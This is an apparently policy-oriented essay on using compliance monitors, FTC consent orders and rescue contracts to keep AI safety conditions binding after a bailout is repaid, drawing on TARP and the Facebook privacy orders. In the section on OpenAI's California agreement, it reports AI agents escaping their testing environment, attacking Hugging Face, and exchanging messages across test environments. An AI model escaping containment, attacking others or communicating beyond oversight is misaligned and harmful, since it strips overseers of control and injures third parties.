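# Independent Compliance Monitors and Twenty-Year Consent Orders: Could They Keep AI Safety Conditions Enforceable After a Rescue Is Repaid?

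## Why rescue conditions end at repayment, and what a monitor is

An independent compliance monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company keeps the promises it made in a legal settlement, and who reports to the government or a court. The company usually pays for the monitor. US authorities have mostly used monitors on companies they accused of breaking the law. Some settlements with an outside examiner last twenty years.

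The same tools could serve a government that rescues a company. A rescue is public money, a guarantee or a purchase that keeps a failing company or its infrastructure running, and the government can ask for promises in return. It might ask a developer of advanced AI to run safety tests before each release, or to protect its models better against theft. A surviving condition is a promise that still binds the company after it has repaid the public money. Surviving conditions are hard to get, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

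### A lender's power ends with the debt

A lender can set rules for a borrower because the borrower owes it money. If the borrower breaks the rules, the lender can call in the loan or refuse the next one. Once the borrower has repaid, the agreement and its rules end.

The US bank rescues of 2008 and 2009 followed this pattern closely. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) in October 2008. The Treasury had invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions through TARP's first program for banks by the end of 2009, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the program's special inspector general (SIGTARP). The Treasury was technically an investor, since it took preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and typically carry no vote. A bank repaid by buying the shares back.

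The money came with limits on executive pay, which Congress tightened in February 2009 after news stories about bonuses at rescued firms. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011) describes the result. Congress banned pay that encouraged excessive risk, required firms to be able to take back bonuses based on wrong figures, and limited incentive pay to a third of total pay. The Treasury also appointed a Special Master, Kenneth Feinberg, with power over the pay of top employees at the seven companies that had received "exceptional assistance", among them Bank of America, Citigroup, the insurer AIG and General Motors. Feinberg generally limited cash salaries to $500,000. Across the seven firms, the total pay of the 25 highest earners fell by an average of 54.8 percent between 2008 and 2009.

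So the conditions had real force, but only for a time. The U.S. Treasury's *Executive Compensation Program Overview* states that the restrictions apply as long as a recipient's obligations to the Treasury are outstanding. Feinberg's own formula even rewarded repayment by letting executives cash in each installment of their stock a year earlier if the company paid back everything it owed. The original terms generally made a bank wait three years before it could repay, but Congress abolished that wait in the same February 2009 law that tightened the pay limits. The law also provided that the Treasury, after consulting the bank's regulator, "shall permit" repayment.

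The banks used the opening quickly. Regulators had put the country's 19 largest financial institutions through stress tests, and 17 of those had taken money from the program. Nine of the 17 repaid in June 2009. In November the Federal Reserve set a stricter test for the eight weaker ones: a bank that wanted to leave at once had to raise at least one dollar of new common stock for every two dollars it repaid. Bank of America owed $45 billion, so it needed to raise $22.5 billion. SIGTARP recounts that the bank submitted 11 proposals between November 4 and December 1, and all fell short. The bank insisted on a full and immediate exit, citing the market's view of it and the Special Master's restrictions. The regulators gave way, and on December 9 it repaid in full after raising $19.3 billion. Their criteria for leaving covered capital, lending and access to markets, but not pay.

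After Bank of America repaid its exceptional assistance, it stopped paying salaries in stock and raised the cash pay of several senior executives, the Congressional Oversight Panel found. The Treasury office that checked compliance with the pay rules ended its reviews of Bank of America and Citigroup because both had repaid their exceptional assistance. But Silvers (2010), a member of the panel, pointed out that Citigroup left the Special Master's control while the Treasury still had tens of billions of dollars of rescue money invested in its common stock.

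It is harder to say how far the pay limits drove the rush to repay. Two former Bank of America executives told the inspector general's auditors that pay was an important factor, according to Senate testimony by Hyde (2012), an official of that office. The bank's executives also said it was one of many. Wilson and Wu (2012), in *Escaping TARP*, found that recipients with high chief executive pay in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early in 2009. The first eight recipients, which took $165 billion of the $245 billion paid out, all left at least in part. But the early leavers also tended to be larger, with stronger capital and fewer bad loans, so the banks with most reason to escape the pay limits may also have been the ones best able to repay. The association fits the executives' accounts but does not show how much pay mattered.

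A study summarized by Boston College found that 35 of 263 publicly traded banks approved for TARP money, about 13 percent, turned it down and so never came under its conditions. Banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse, and the banks that refused did just as well as those that accepted. A condition that disadvantages managers can therefore deter a company from accepting a rescue as well as push it to repay one sooner, at least where the company has other ways to survive.

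The pay limits existed largely to protect the taxpayers' investment. Once that investment was repaid, there was less to protect, so it would be unfair to call the lapse of the limits a design failure. Feinberg testified that Congress and the administration had made clear that getting the seven companies to repay was "the single most important thing" he could do. An AI safety condition has a different purpose. If a developer's model could help someone build a weapon, or if thieves could copy it, repayment does not reduce the danger. Such a condition needs its own legal basis, which the government has to obtain while the company still needs the money.

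### The AI bailout debate in late 2026

Whether any government will be in a position to bargain with a failing AI developer is an open question. Serious debate about this in Washington began in November 2025, when remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the prospect of federal support. Trump administration officials told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Gizmodo reported that David Sacks, then the president's lead AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

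Many people still expect the industry to ask for a bailout. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argued that its executives were already preparing the case for one, and urged Democrats to refuse. Their organization, the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch, went further in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), asking Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance.

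The main statement of that view in Congress is a House resolution that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced in late October 2026. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes both new funds and "exceptional regulatory support" for companies that face collapse because of stress in the AI market. It cites the trillions of dollars in debt that AI-related firms hold and the market value of a single firm, which equals roughly 16 percent of US gross domestic product. Under the resolution, failing firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy, and public help would go to workers, households and retirement savings. As Luckey (2026) explained in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, the resolution is nonbinding. It does not change existing law on federal assistance.

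Thirteen Democrats put their names to the resolution. Days later their party won control of Congress, and Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, read the resolution as a preview of the new House's position. Some conservatives agree with its substance. Bolt (2026), in *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, told Republicans to embrace it. This makes a rescue less likely, though a crisis can change minds quickly. In 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue on September 29 and passed it four days later.

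Other proposals would tie the government to the industry without calling it a rescue. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump spoke warmly in June 2026 of making the public a partner in AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes reports the next month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds a 5 percent stake. Quartz reported a senator's objection that a government that owns part of an AI company has reason to rescue it, and to go easy on its safety in the meantime. The objection also applies to rescues, because a Treasury waiting to be repaid gains when the company earns more and may not welcome a safety condition that slows a product down.

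Few people in this debate want to attach conditions. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, comes closest. In *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, it asks Congress to put binding, enforceable terms on existing federal support for data centers. The terms would cover how and where companies build, including deference to state and local authorities, and the institute says they should not be used to justify new funding. The proposal does not cover the safety of AI models or what happens after a company repays.

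No AI developer appears to have received a rescue so far, meaning public support that kept it from failing. But AI Now's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already begun, citing direct federal investment in AI companies, tax subsidies for data centers and government help with foreign sales. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) makes a similar charge against a pending bill on construction permits. These measures may well be generous, but they help an industry expand rather than save a company from collapse, and only a company near collapse has much reason to accept conditions that last twenty years. Evidence on how conditions might work after repayment therefore has to come from companies outside AI that signed long settlements for other reasons.

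### The people and the papers

Those settlements use three kinds of outsider, who differ in independence. A monitor checks the company's compliance with all or a defined part of the settlement and answers to the government or the court. An assessor is an outside firm that examines a company's privacy or security program at fixed intervals under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A compliance consultant is an adviser the company itself retains under a settlement, and is less independent than a monitor.

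A monitor's authority comes from a legal document. Four types of document are common, and they differ mainly in how involved a judge is. In criminal cases, the US Department of Justice (DOJ) usually represents the government.

| Document | What it is | The court's part |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A negotiated settlement between the government and a company | The court enters it as its own order and can punish a breach as contempt |
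| FTC consent order | A negotiated order that the FTC issues itself, normally for twenty years | None when the FTC issues it; a breach brings civil penalties |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Prosecutors file charges, then drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set term | The charges sit before a judge during the term |
| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | Prosecutors file no charge, or drop one already filed, in return for promises | Little or none |

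In all four, the company's duty comes from the settlement it signed rather than from a debt, so the duty continues after a loan is repaid. This makes them attractive to anyone who wants a rescue condition to last. But each normally begins with a suspected breach of the law, and a company that runs out of money may not be suspected of one.

### Having a program and obeying the law

Much of what these outsiders examine is a compliance program, meaning the written rules, training, staff and internal checks a company uses to try to stay within the law. How thorough the program is doesn't establish whether the company has broken the law.

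The bank rescues had this problem too. The Treasury's Office of Internal Review had to monitor pay practices at more than 760 rescued companies, and it judged the vast majority compliant. But the special inspector general found in 2010 that the Treasury's earlier reviews had relied heavily on the companies' own disclosures. The Congressional Oversight Panel noted with approval that the inspector general wanted the Treasury to go beyond confirming that companies had adequate procedures, "by independently testing participants' compliance". The panel also complained that the office had not published any documents, so outsiders could not check its verdicts.

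An AI developer could have a written policy that every new model must pass a safety test before release, a committee to enforce the policy, and records showing that all staff took the training, yet still release a model in March without the test. A monitor who reads the policy and interviews the committee will find a sound program, but would find the breach by comparing the release dates with the test results. This matters most at the end of a monitor's term, when the monitor usually gives a certification, a formal statement that the program meets the settlement's standard. That statement can be accurate even if the company is breaking its promises.

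Any such arrangement raises three questions: whether the monitor stays independent of the company, how much the monitoring costs, and whether the company complies. Three companies' records offer evidence on these questions. Facebook, now called Meta, accepted FTC consent orders in 2012 and 2020 under which outside assessors examine its privacy program. Volkswagen took on an independent monitor after it pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges arising from its cheating on US diesel emissions tests. Boeing settled a fraud charge over its 737 MAX airliner first through a deferred prosecution agreement and later through a non-prosecution agreement with a compliance consultant, and it never had a court-supervised monitor.

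## Choosing a legal instrument that outlasts the loan

A condition that has to outlast a debt needs a document that sets a duty, a term and a penalty separate from those of the debt. The six common options in US law are the four settlement documents described above, a guilty plea after which a judge puts the company on probation, and the rescue contract itself.

| Instrument | Usual and maximum length | Who enforces it | The court's role | Price of breach |
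|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consent order | Twenty years by default; no statutory maximum | The FTC and the DOJ | None at the start; a federal court decides on penalties | Up to $53,088 per violation, or per day of a continuing failure, and injunctions |
| Court consent decree | Whatever the parties agree; can be indefinite | The agency or state that sued | A judge approves the decree and supervises it | Contempt, including fines that grow until the company complies |
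| Guilty plea with probation | One to five years for a felony | Prosecutors and the court's probation office | A judge sets the conditions and supervises them | A new sentence for the original crime |
| DPA | About three years; no statutory maximum | The DOJ | A judge approves the pause before trial but has little say over terms | Trial on the filed charges, with the company's own admissions as evidence |
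| NPA | Two or three years; no statutory maximum | The DOJ | Little or none | Criminal charges |
| Rescue contract | Usually until repayment; can be longer if the parties agree | The agency that lent the money | An ordinary civil suit after a breach | Damages, a sum agreed in advance, or an order to perform |

An FTC order, a consent decree or a contract can last twenty years, but the criminal instruments, DPAs and NPAs, rarely come close. Although no statute caps their length, prosecutors usually ask for about three years, the term of Boeing's 2021 DPA. A much longer agreement would also become harder to enforce over time, because prosecutors would be threatening a trial over old conduct after witnesses had left or forgotten what happened. Judges can do little to toughen these agreements, since a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) that a judge may not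 block a DPA for being too lenient.

### Where the twenty-year and five-year terms come from

The twenty-year term began as a way to shorten FTC orders. From 1914 to 1995 the agency's orders had no end date, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) recounts in a paper critical of long orders. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Duration of Competition and Consumer Protection Orders* (1995), new administrative orders ordinarily end after twenty years unless the government has gone to federal court to enforce them. A companion rule, the FTC's *Duration of Existing Competition and Consumer Protection Orders* (1995), extended the policy to older orders, and thousands of them ended when it took effect on January 2, 1996. According to the FTC, then-chairman Robert Pitofsky wanted to free the agency's resources for "today's bad actors".

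FTC orders now usually state that they end twenty years after the FTC issues them or twenty years after the government last sues over a breach, whichever is later. A company that keeps breaking its order can therefore stay under it much longer than twenty years. The twenty-year limit never covered federal court orders, which can still run indefinitely.

No statute sets the twenty-year term, so the FTC can change it without Congress, and may do so soon. In June 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that staff were reviewing the default, with no timetable for a decision. "The order length should fit the crime and the risk of recurrence", he said. Many of the orders issued under him are already shorter than twenty years. Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026) argues for a change because other federal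 agencies' orders expire far sooner. John Villafranco, a lawyer who co-wrote a proposal for a ten-year limit, told MLex that orders should be shorter because technology changes fast.

Ferguson's test would fit a rescued AI developer badly, because the company would have committed no crime against which to measure the term, and the danger from a stolen model does not shrink as the company's record improves. Villafranco's point is stronger, since a test written for the models of 2026 will be useless long before 2046. That is a reason to let the technical details change during the term, but the duty to submit to outside testing could stay. A government that wants a twenty-year term would be wise to state and justify it in the order, because the default may not last.

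Under the federal sentencing statute, probation for a felony lasts between one and five years, for companies as well as people. Prosecutors can't lengthen it by charging more crimes, because separate terms of probation run at the same time. A monitor whose authority rests on probation therefore normally has five years at most.

### The real-dispute requirement

Federal judges will not turn every agreement into a court order. The leading statement of the rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), also called *Local No. 93*. An organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland for discrimination in hiring, assignments and promotions. The organization and the city agreed on a consent decree, but the union representing most of the city's firefighters objected.

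The Court upheld the decree and set out the requirements for consent decrees. A decree must arise from, and help resolve, a dispute that the court has the power to hear. Its terms must fall within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law on which the complaint is based.

Of the six instruments, only the rescue contract requires no accusation of wrongdoing, and needing a rescue is not an offense. A developer that can't pay its suppliers may have broken its contracts with them, but it has not wronged the United States, so the government's lawyers would have no grounds for a complaint. The FTC likewise must have reason to believe that a company has broken the law before it can issue the complaint that accompanies an order. A judge can accept a guilty plea only if the facts support it, and a DPA or an NPA settles charges that prosecutors could bring.

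The decision also helps anyone who does have a claim. The parties can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, so a decree can include a monitor even if the underlying law doesn't mention one. The US Supreme Court held that an outsider who joins the case can present evidence and objections but cannot block the decree merely by withholding consent. A developer's shareholders could therefore object to a safety decree but not veto it. But a decree cannot impose duties on someone who has not agreed to them, so a cloud company whose servers hold the developer's models would have to sign too.

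### Contract terms that survive repayment

The simplest way to avoid the dispute requirement is to put the safety terms in the rescue contract and state that they continue after repayment. This is called a survival clause, and confidentiality agreements often contain one. A separate safety agreement, signed on the same day and with its own twenty-year term, would achieve the same result more clearly. The company would be making both the repayment and safety promises in return for the rescue, so repaying the money would discharge only the repayment promises.

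A contract's weak point is the remedy for breach, since damages only compensate for a loss. If a developer releases a model without the promised test and nothing goes wrong, the Treasury has lost almost nothing. Parties usually address this by agreeing in advance on a sum to be paid on breach. Courts will enforce that sum if it is a reasonable forecast of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if its purpose is to punish.

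The Supreme Court applied that distinction to the government's own contracts in *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947). A company that had sold the government dried eggs missed the inspection deadline, but the eggs were ready by the time the government asked for delivery, so the lapse caused no delay. The Court treated the agreed sum as a penalty and would not enforce it. A skipped AI safety test that has not yet caused harm is much like that missed inspection deadline.

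A drafter could reduce this risk in several ways. The agreed sum could cover the government's cost of running the missing test itself. That is a real and measurable loss, but probably too small to deter a large developer. The contract could also let the government ask a judge to order the test. Or the Treasury could take warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and cancel some of them each year that the monitor finds the company in compliance. A company that failed to comply would then lose a reward instead of paying a penalty. But the government would remain a potential shareholder, with an interest in the share price.

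The agency that lent the money can also usually waive a contract term by agreement with the company, without asking a judge. Regulators gave way to Bank of America in 2009, and an AI developer could apply the same pressure. If the developer fails again, bankruptcy law might let it reject the contract, as it does with many contracts that both sides are still performing. The government might then be left with a claim for money alongside the other creditors.

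### A statute written for the rescue

Congress could remove the need for a dispute by letting an agency issue a safety order to any company that takes rescue money. Banking law already contains something similar. Federal bank regulators can act against a bank for breaking a written agreement with them, or a written condition they imposed when granting one of its requests, without showing that the bank broke any other law. Their orders last until the regulator or a court lifts them.

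A rescue statute could copy this arrangement. The company's request for money would replace the bank's request, and breaking the condition would itself be the offense. The statute could also set penalties as a share of revenue, which would avoid both the contract rule against penalties and the fixed amounts in the FTC Act. On paper, this is the strongest of the four routes.

It is also the hardest to get. Members of Congress who oppose any rescue have little reason to write its terms in advance. If a crisis changed their minds, they might have only days to draft a law, as Congress did in 2008. A clause drafted beforehand would stand a much better chance. There might also be no bill to attach it to, since an administration could try to rescue a developer with its existing lending powers. A later Congress can also undo what an earlier one enacted. Congress took about four months to abolish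 the three-year wait in the original bank rescue terms.

### A complaint filed together with its settlement

If the government does have a claim against the developer, it can settle before it sues. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a typical case in which the DOJ and the city of Hialeah, Florida, negotiated a settlement of an employment discrimination claim. On June 7, 1994, the DOJ filed its complaint, and the same day both sides asked the court to enter the settlement as a consent decree.

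This is routine, and it satisfies the dispute requirement as long as the claim is real. The judge still examines the deal. In Hialeah, the trial judge refused to approve the part that would have given some applicants new seniority at the expense of serving employees, and the appeals court agreed.

AI developers already faced a number of legal claims by late 2026. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) cites reports from the end of September that an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. If the FTC found that a developer had misled customers about its security, it could settle the case with a consent order or seek a decree in court. Either could plausibly require better protection for the models and regular outside assessments.

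However, the claim limits what the decree can contain. A complaint about security supports security terms, but gives much less support to a duty to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the company also made false statements about such tests. A rescue negotiator may find that the available claim has little to do with the most important safety condition.

This arrangement could also be abused. An official who controlled both the money and the decision to sue could press a weak claim on a company that needed the loan too badly to refuse, and both parties before the judge would want the deal. It would help to keep the two decisions in separate agencies, with the Treasury negotiating the loan and the FTC or the DOJ deciding, on the evidence, whether there was anything to settle.

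### The OpenAI agreements with Delaware and California

The nearest thing to a precedent is OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, for which the company needed the government's acquiescence rather than its money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It wanted to turn the business under the nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities.

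Both agreed not to object in return for lasting promises, and neither had to prove an offense. A government negotiating a rescue would make much the same exchange.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what the state secured after a review of just over a year. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

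California put similar promises into a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It has no end date, so it can outlast an FTC order. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, and disputes go to the state's Superior Court in San Francisco.

The rest of the agreement is weaker. It sets no penalty for a breach. The nonprofit controls the company only as long as it holds a special class of stock, called Class N, and its own board can give that stock up. The agreement entitles the state to 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, but not to a veto.

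The agreement also has no monitor. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the major changes that require notice. The state relies on meetings for day-to-day information, with senior company executives to be available every quarter and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year.

Critics immediately saw gaps in OpenAI's agreement with California. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

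Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, reviewed OpenAI's compliance that September and reported mixed findings. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, had testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, so the committee has some real power. But the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and it could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. OpenAI had promised that within a year a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board. After ten months, it had not named one, and its two new directors had each joined both boards.

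California responded with its general powers. It served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

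The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which the state could have used against any developer, with or without an agreement. If the allegations are right, a year of scheduled meetings showed the state little of what was going wrong inside the company. A monitor with access to the test logs might have noticed months earlier. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had seen agents from separate test environments exchanging messages in May.

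The suit gives California the real dispute it lacked in 2025. If OpenAI settles, the state could ask for a court order that includes a monitor and penalties. This is the method of filing a complaint together with its settlement.

Other states and developers could not easily repeat the 2025 bargain because it depended on OpenAI's origins as a charity. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have no charity in control of their boards. A state would need another source of power over those companies, such as consumer protection law, and would again have to look for a breach.

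### What a breach costs under section 5(l)

Section 5(l) of the FTC Act sets the penalty for violating an FTC order, which the government has to sue in federal court to collect. Each violation is a separate offense, and if the company keeps failing to obey, each day of the failure counts as one. The most a court can award is the maximum penalty per offense multiplied by the number of offenses. The court can also issue an injunction, for example to make the company withdraw a product.

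The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, an amount set in January 2025, according to the online federal regulation *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR). Agencies normally raise it for inflation every year, but the White House budget office (OMB) told them not to in 2026 because, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a lapse in government funding had left no consumer price figure for October 2025.

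Google's 2012 payment shows how the formula applied to a large company. In October 2011, an FTC order over Buzz, Google's social network, barred the company from misleading users about their control over their data. Within months, a Stanford researcher, Jonathan Mayer, found that Google was placing advertising cookies in Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged that Google had told Safari users their default settings would block such cookies. Google denied liability but agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order.

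The maximum penalty per violation was then $16,000, so $22.5 million equaled the maximum for about 1,400 violations, although Safari had many millions of users. Google's revenue in 2011 was $37.9 billion, so it took in the amount of the penalty in a little over five hours.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that earns $17 billion a quarter, or about $187 million a day. Suppose an FTC order requires it to have an outsider test each model before release, but it releases one model without the test and keeps it on sale for 400 days. If a court counts violations by the day, the maximum penalty is 400 × $53,088, or $21,235,200. If the court instead counts a separate violation against each affected user, the maximum could be far higher.

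| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day of breach | 400 | $21.2 million | 2.7 hours |
| Each of 100,000 users | 100,000 | $5.3 billion | 28 days |
| Each of 1 million users | 1,000,000 | $53.1 billion | 284 days |

If the penalty is counted by the day, it is trivial. The developer takes in the daily penalty of $53,088 about every 25 seconds, and over the 400 days the total comes to less than 0.03 percent of its revenue. A company that gained even one day's sales by skipping the test would make more than it paid in penalties. Only counting by user produces penalties large enough for such a company to notice, on the scale of the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in 2019.

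Courts have accepted large counts of violations, but they don't have to impose the maximum penalty for each one. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), an appeals court agreed that each of 17,940,521 pieces of mail was a separate violation of an FTC order. It upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents apiece. Judges weigh the company's good faith, the harm to the public, the company's gains and its ability to pay. At ten cents per violation, the developer would pay $100,000 for one violation against each of a million users.

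The number of violations also depends on the type of promise broken. If a developer falsely states that a model has passed its tests, a court has a basis for counting one violation for each user who read the statement. A missed test is a failure toward the government, so it is more natural to count it by the day. Under an FTC order, a developer would therefore face a heavier penalty for lying about a safety test than for not running one. A consent decree handles missed tests better, because a judge who finds a company in contempt has no fixed daily maximum and can set a fine large enough to make it comply.

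## Writing terms an outsider can test: the Facebook orders

A penalty matters only if someone can show that the company broke its order, which depends on the order's wording. Facebook's case is useful because the FTC wrote the company's privacy duties in 2012, rewrote them in 2020 and proposed to rewrite them again in 2023.

### The 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of telling people they could keep their information private, then repeatedly letting others see it. For example, Facebook told users that nobody could reach their photos and videos after they deleted their accounts, but the files stayed accessible. Facebook denied wrongdoing. It still accepted an order and gave up its right to contest it, according to the case history in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*.

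The order barred Facebook from making false statements about privacy, including how far users could control who saw their information. An outsider can test a term like that by comparing what Facebook told users with what its software did.

The order also required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. It is much harder to say what would breach this term. Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford Law School who had worked at the FTC, pointed out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018) that it arguably required only a program designed to address the risks, not reasonable privacy protection. Gray added that the government would have to prove any breach in court, with no agreed standard of what was reasonable.

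A court might even refuse to enforce such a term. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit struck down an FTC data-security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, as unenforceably vague. Pub K Group's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes* links that ruling to the agency's later efforts to strengthen its orders. Like Facebook's order, LabMD's had called for a reasonably designed program. The ruling did not undo Facebook's order, because Facebook had agreed to it, while LabMD had fought its own. But a judge deciding whether to fine Facebook would have had the same difficulty working out exactly what the company had failed to do.

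Facebook had to obtain an independent professional's assessment of the program every two years. Press interviews collected by Gray show that FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure that Facebook and Google, which had accepted a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". James Kohm, an enforcement official, predicted that an audit might take six months and did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures".

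### What PwC examined

Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which used a method called attestation. Facebook's managers first write statements, known as management assertions, about their program and list the controls that support each one. A control is an internal rule or check, such as privacy training for new staff. The accountants then test the controls and give an opinion on whether they work.

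Facebook told the FTC in a letter that its program consisted of nine assertions and 61 controls (Facebook, 2015). Facebook's managers had therefore written the standard that PwC used to judge them. Gray quoted a security expert who compared this type of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar and the certifier confirms only that the athlete cleared it.

*Can FTC consent orders police privacy*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws the same distinction between an audit, which measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, and an assessment, which can use a standard the company set for itself. The order required an assessment, though FTC officials often called it an audit.

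PwC did test Facebook's controls, but it is hard to know how well. The public versions of its reports are heavily redacted, and accountants use the word "test" broadly enough to include an interview in which an employee confirms that a control exists. In Gray's example, an assessor might check that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set up an account with a weak one.

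Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, had raised similar doubts in *Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* (2016). He asked how Google's first assessment, whose public version ran to 22 pages, could cover all the data collected by the company's many products. Gray found that the Google assessments checked just seven points, one of which was that Google had a written privacy program. But Gray thought that an attestation with detailed enough criteria would look much like an audit, and that the FTC could have demanded better criteria or refused attestations altogether.

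FTC staff did notice one gap. Facebook was buying other companies, and in June 2015 the staff asked whether PwC had examined how each purchase affected the privacy program. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, "our client", and said it had left out any company that Facebook ran as an independent business, unless the company used Facebook's own controls. Facebook argued that the order covered only the practices of Facebook, Inc.

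The staff had the same concern about the next assessment, in 2017, according to emails obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group (EPIC (2018)). This time Facebook replied that it had added a control for acquisitions in 2015 and that PwC had tested it. PwC's letter, three short paragraphs long, confirmed that Facebook's description matched the report and that PwC had tested the controls, but gave no further results.

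### The Cambridge Analytica period

These assessments missed the largest privacy scandal in Facebook's history. In 2014 a personality-quiz app collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app. Its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook executives learned of this in December 2015 but did not tell the affected users at the time.

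PwC's next report covered February 2015 to February 2017, which included the month when the executives found out. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) quotes a qualification in PwC's opinion, which was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". CBS News noted that the public version of the report does not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

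PwC may have been right about every control it tested. But its opinion was about the program Facebook had described, and a program can run as described while apps collect data that users believe is private. An assessor could have tested for this directly, simply and cheaply by opening an account with the strictest sharing settings, having a friend of that account install an app, and recording what the app received.

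Gray observed that the assessors did not seem to check Google's and Facebook's wider public statements about privacy against the companies' conduct. The assessors concentrated on the order's vague term rather than its most testable one, the ban on false statements.

### The 2019 complaint and the $5 billion penalty

The FTC began a new investigation in 2018, after the scandal became public. In July 2019 the DOJ filed a complaint on the FTC's behalf, together with a settlement that Facebook had already accepted. The DOJ accused Facebook of breaking the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data and about what it shared with others, and by failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program.

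The most detailed allegations concerned apps that collected data about a user's friends. The FTC (2019) alleged that four months after the 2012 order became final, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page warning that friends' apps could receive a user's information, but continued the sharing. It also alleged that some apps still received friends' data in June 2018, although Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would stop letting apps collect it. On that account, the sharing continued through all of the first three assessment periods.

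The FTC also based its claim about the privacy program on specific conduct. It alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen app developers before giving them access to user data, and that it often treated rule-breaking developers more leniently if they brought in money. These details made it easier to argue about whether the program was "reasonable", but no court ruled on that because the case settled.

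Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous penalty worldwide for a privacy or data-security violation. That was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued that it didn't fix the problems behind the violations or do enough to deter new ones.

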